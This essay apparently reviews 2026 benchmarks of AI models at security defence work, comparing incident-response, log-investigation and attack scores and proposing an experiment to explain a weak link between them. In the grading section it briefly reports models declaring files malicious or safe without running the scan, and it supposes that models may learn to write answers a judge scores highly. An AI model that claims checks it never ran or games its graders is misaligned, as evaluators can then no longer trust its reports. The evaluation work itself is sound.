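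The weak effect of reasoning may have more to do with exams than with defence. DeepSeek-R1, for example, beat DeepSeek-V3 at hacking tasks but not on a security exam. Extra reasoning helps little if a model doesn't know what a particular system call usually means. It may still help somewhat, because when *CT0* (2026) reran 478 of the malware questions, limited thinking was the only method it tried that beat short, fixed-format answers.

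### Cleaning up after a break-in

Incident response is closer to the long tasks in a cyber range. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked ten cloud machines and saved a copy of each disk. An agent receives the copy, along with alerts and scan results, and has to report what happened and write a repair plan. Only 30–40% of the attackers' actions triggered alerts, so the agent has to search for the rest. Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models in the test.

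The benchmark tests 52 skills through 280 checkpoints. One group of skills concerns persistence mechanisms, which are changes an intruder makes to keep access after a restart. At each checkpoint, an agent can earn three points for detection (finding the problem, supporting the finding with evidence and identifying the cause) and two for planning (proposing a repair that is correct and complete).

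The table sets four models' scores beside their results on ExploitBench, the browser-exploit test.

| Model | ExploitBench: flaws with a working exploit component (of 41) | SecRespond: detection | SecRespond: planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 54.8% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 65.8% | 43.0% |

Kimi K2.6 built no exploit components but wrote better repair plans than Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the two tests used different scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.7 refused one of the ten SecRespond tasks, so its averages cover the other nine.

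All 23 models did better at detection than at planning. They typically removed the malware they could see but didn't replace leaked passwords, or didn't check that the company's service still worked. They also followed the alerts instead of searching the whole disk, so they missed many persistence mechanisms.

Wang, Chen and colleagues then gave some models written guidance based on the routines of Alibaba's incident-response team. The guidance contained no facts about the ten machines. GPT-5.4's planning score on one machine rose from 26% to 83%, and Claude Opus 4.7's detection of persistence mechanisms rose from 68% to 88%. However, GLM-5.1's detection score fell 12 points on one machine, perhaps because the model stopped searching when it reached the end of the guidance.

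These gains suggest that the models lacked procedural knowledge, but the guidance also included templates for reports and repair plans. GPT-5.4 presumably already knew that a company should replace a leaked password. The templates may have prompted it to include that step, or shown it what the graders counted as a complete plan.

### Attack and defence at the same price

*Beyond Success Rate* compares agents on attack and defence tasks under the same spending limits. The attack tasks come from Cybench. The defence tasks are 31 questions from BOTS v1, a public competition in which analysts search a fictional company's logs to investigate a defaced website and a ransomware infection. The table shows the results at a limit of $2.10 per attempt.

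| Model | Cybench tasks solved | Cost per solved task | BOTS points earned | Cost per 1,000 BOTS points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | $1.16 | 81% | $6.76 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86% | $1.45 | 73% | $5.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | $3.18 | 94% | $2.98 |

Of these three models, Claude Opus 4.8 was the weakest and most expensive attacker but the best and cheapest defender. It made 603 tool calls across the BOTS runs, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450. The paper concludes that defence depends more on disciplined searching than on a large budget.

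The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 added 18.8 points to Opus 4.8's Cybench score and only 2.6 to its BOTS score, but the model already had 91% of the BOTS points, so it had little left to gain. GPT-5.5 gained more on BOTS (6.9 points) than on Cybench (2.6). DeepSeek v4 Flash fits the conclusion better, because doubling its limit to $4.20 raised its BOTS score by less than one point even though it had plenty of room to improve.

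Of the 14 models tested on Cybench with the $2.10 limit, Claude Fable 5 refused every task. Across the other 13, attack and defence scores have a correlation of 0.86. For the GPT-5.6 models, this uses later results, from after OpenAI had verified the testers' account, because refusals had distorted the earlier ones. Among the ten models that solved more than 70% of the Cybench tasks, the correlation falls to 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.35 to 0.81. Weak models do badly at both kinds of work, but a strong model's attack score is a poor predictor of how well it will defend.

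Memory may also have raised some of the BOTS scores, since the competition dates from 2017. Given only the questions, without logs or tools, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 55%. GPT-5.6 Terra earned 18% that way but 92% with the logs, so its score with the logs is better evidence of skill at investigation.

### Do coding and mathematics help defenders?

SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* argues that models that excel at coding and mathematics "provide minimal direct gains on security tasks." SentinelLABS is the research arm of SentinelOne, which sells security products and may benefit if customers think general models are not enough.

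The argument rests mainly on CyberSOCEval's finding about extended reasoning and on Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench, in which agents search 57 log tables to answer questions about eight attacks. The best model on ExCyTIn-Bench earned an average reward of 0.368, where a correct answer earns 1.

This evidence does not establish the claim. It shows that reasoning models gained little on CyberSOCEval and that models scored low on a hard test. Low scores don't show that coding skill is useless, because a model could benefit greatly from it and still fail most of the questions. CyberSOCEval also found that larger and newer models do better, which is evidence against the claim. SentinelLABS also cites malware scores between the teens and the high twenties, lower than the 23–34% that Deason and colleagues reported after fixing an error in their code.

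Results from 2026 mostly count against the strong version of the claim. General models earned more than 90% of the points on BOTS. In SecRespond, GLM-5.1 beat its predecessor GLM-5 by 11 points in detection and 13 in planning, and Claude Opus improved over three successive releases, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the earlier Gemini 3 Flash. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80.5% on medium-hard malware tasks, and links a small Llama model's poor results to its weak tool use on a general leaderboard.

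Security training doesn't guarantee better results in defensive work either. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), a general Llama model found 81% of the expected evidence across 17 incidents, while Cisco's security-trained Foundation-Sec-8B found 71%. The paper attributes the Llama model's better result to its ability to reason across several sources, which is a general skill.

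Some defensive tasks remain hard even when the agent doesn't have to search for evidence. In SecLog-Bench, a model receives related evidence from several logs and has to say how far the attack had progressed, or that the evidence is insufficient. The best of eight models was right 44% of the time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, since there are four equally common answers.

A weaker version of SentinelLABS's claim still holds, which is that a high general score is a poor guide to which strong model will defend best. Elastic, which also sells security software, tested different models with the same agent, tools and data, and found that their ranking changed from one defensive task to another. The BOTS and SecRespond results come from models older than GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether the strongest models of late 2026 still differ in this way.

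### Three explanations for a weak link

A lack of security knowledge may be one reason general competence predicts defensive scores poorly. Two results from SecRespond support this explanation. Models improved when given written guidance, and they had little trouble with the machine attacked through Log4j, a famous vulnerability they already knew well.

Another possible reason is missing organisational context, which is neither security knowledge nor general competence. A newly hired expert would lack it, however much they knew about security. General competence helps an agent look it up, but only if somebody has written it down and the agent has access. Deason and colleagues hope to test models within a specific business context, but expect that making the context both complete and realistic will be difficult. An outsider could answer most CyberSOCEval questions from the supplied evidence,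 so missing context can't explain low scores on those questions. It may matter much more in real use than in these tests.

The third is unreliable grading, which weakens any correlation. If r is the true correlation between general and defensive ability, then

observed correlation = r × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models. With a true correlation of 0.8, a general test with a reliability of 0.95 and a defensive test with a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be only 0.55.

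Graders can be wrong in several ways. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that models sometimes gave the right answer for faulty reasons. Elastic found models declaring a file malicious or safe without running the scan, so it caps answers that lack the necessary tool calls at 6 out of 10. SecRespond's grading appears more reliable. Any two of its three language-model judges gave the same score on 72–75% of checkpoints, and on a sample, the judges' scores correlated at 0.96 with a human expert's. But only one expert took part, and the judges and the expert could agree on what a good plan contains and still be wrong.

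### An experiment to separate them

Evaluators could run models with widely different coding scores on the same incidents in the same scaffold. Each model would work under four conditions: with no additions, with a general guide to investigation, with a file about the organisation, and with both. The file might list staff, servers and approved changes. Evaluators could pad the shorter inputs with unrelated text so that all the inputs are equally long.

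The evaluators would also grade every run in two ways. A language model would judge the written plan, and a program would carry out the plan on a copy of the machine, then check whether the intruder could still get in and whether the company's service still worked.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Missing security knowledge | The guide raises scores under both kinds of grading |
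| Missing organisational context | The file raises scores and the guide doesn't |
| Unreliable grading | Coding scores predict the program's results much better than they predict the judge's |

More than one of these results could appear at once, and the size of each would show how much the corresponding explanation matters. If the guide raised only the judge's scores, the models would probably have learned from it to write answers that the judge scores highly.

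For alert triage, evaluators could use pairs of cases with the same alert and the same logs but different files. One file lists the address in the alert as the destination for the company's backups, and the other lists a different address. An agent without the file can't tell the cases apart, so it will be right half the time on average, however much it knows about security. If an agent still fails with the file, the evaluators can give it only the relevant line. If it then succeeds, it had trouble finding the fact, which is a failure of general competence. If it still fails, it may not understand why the fact matters.
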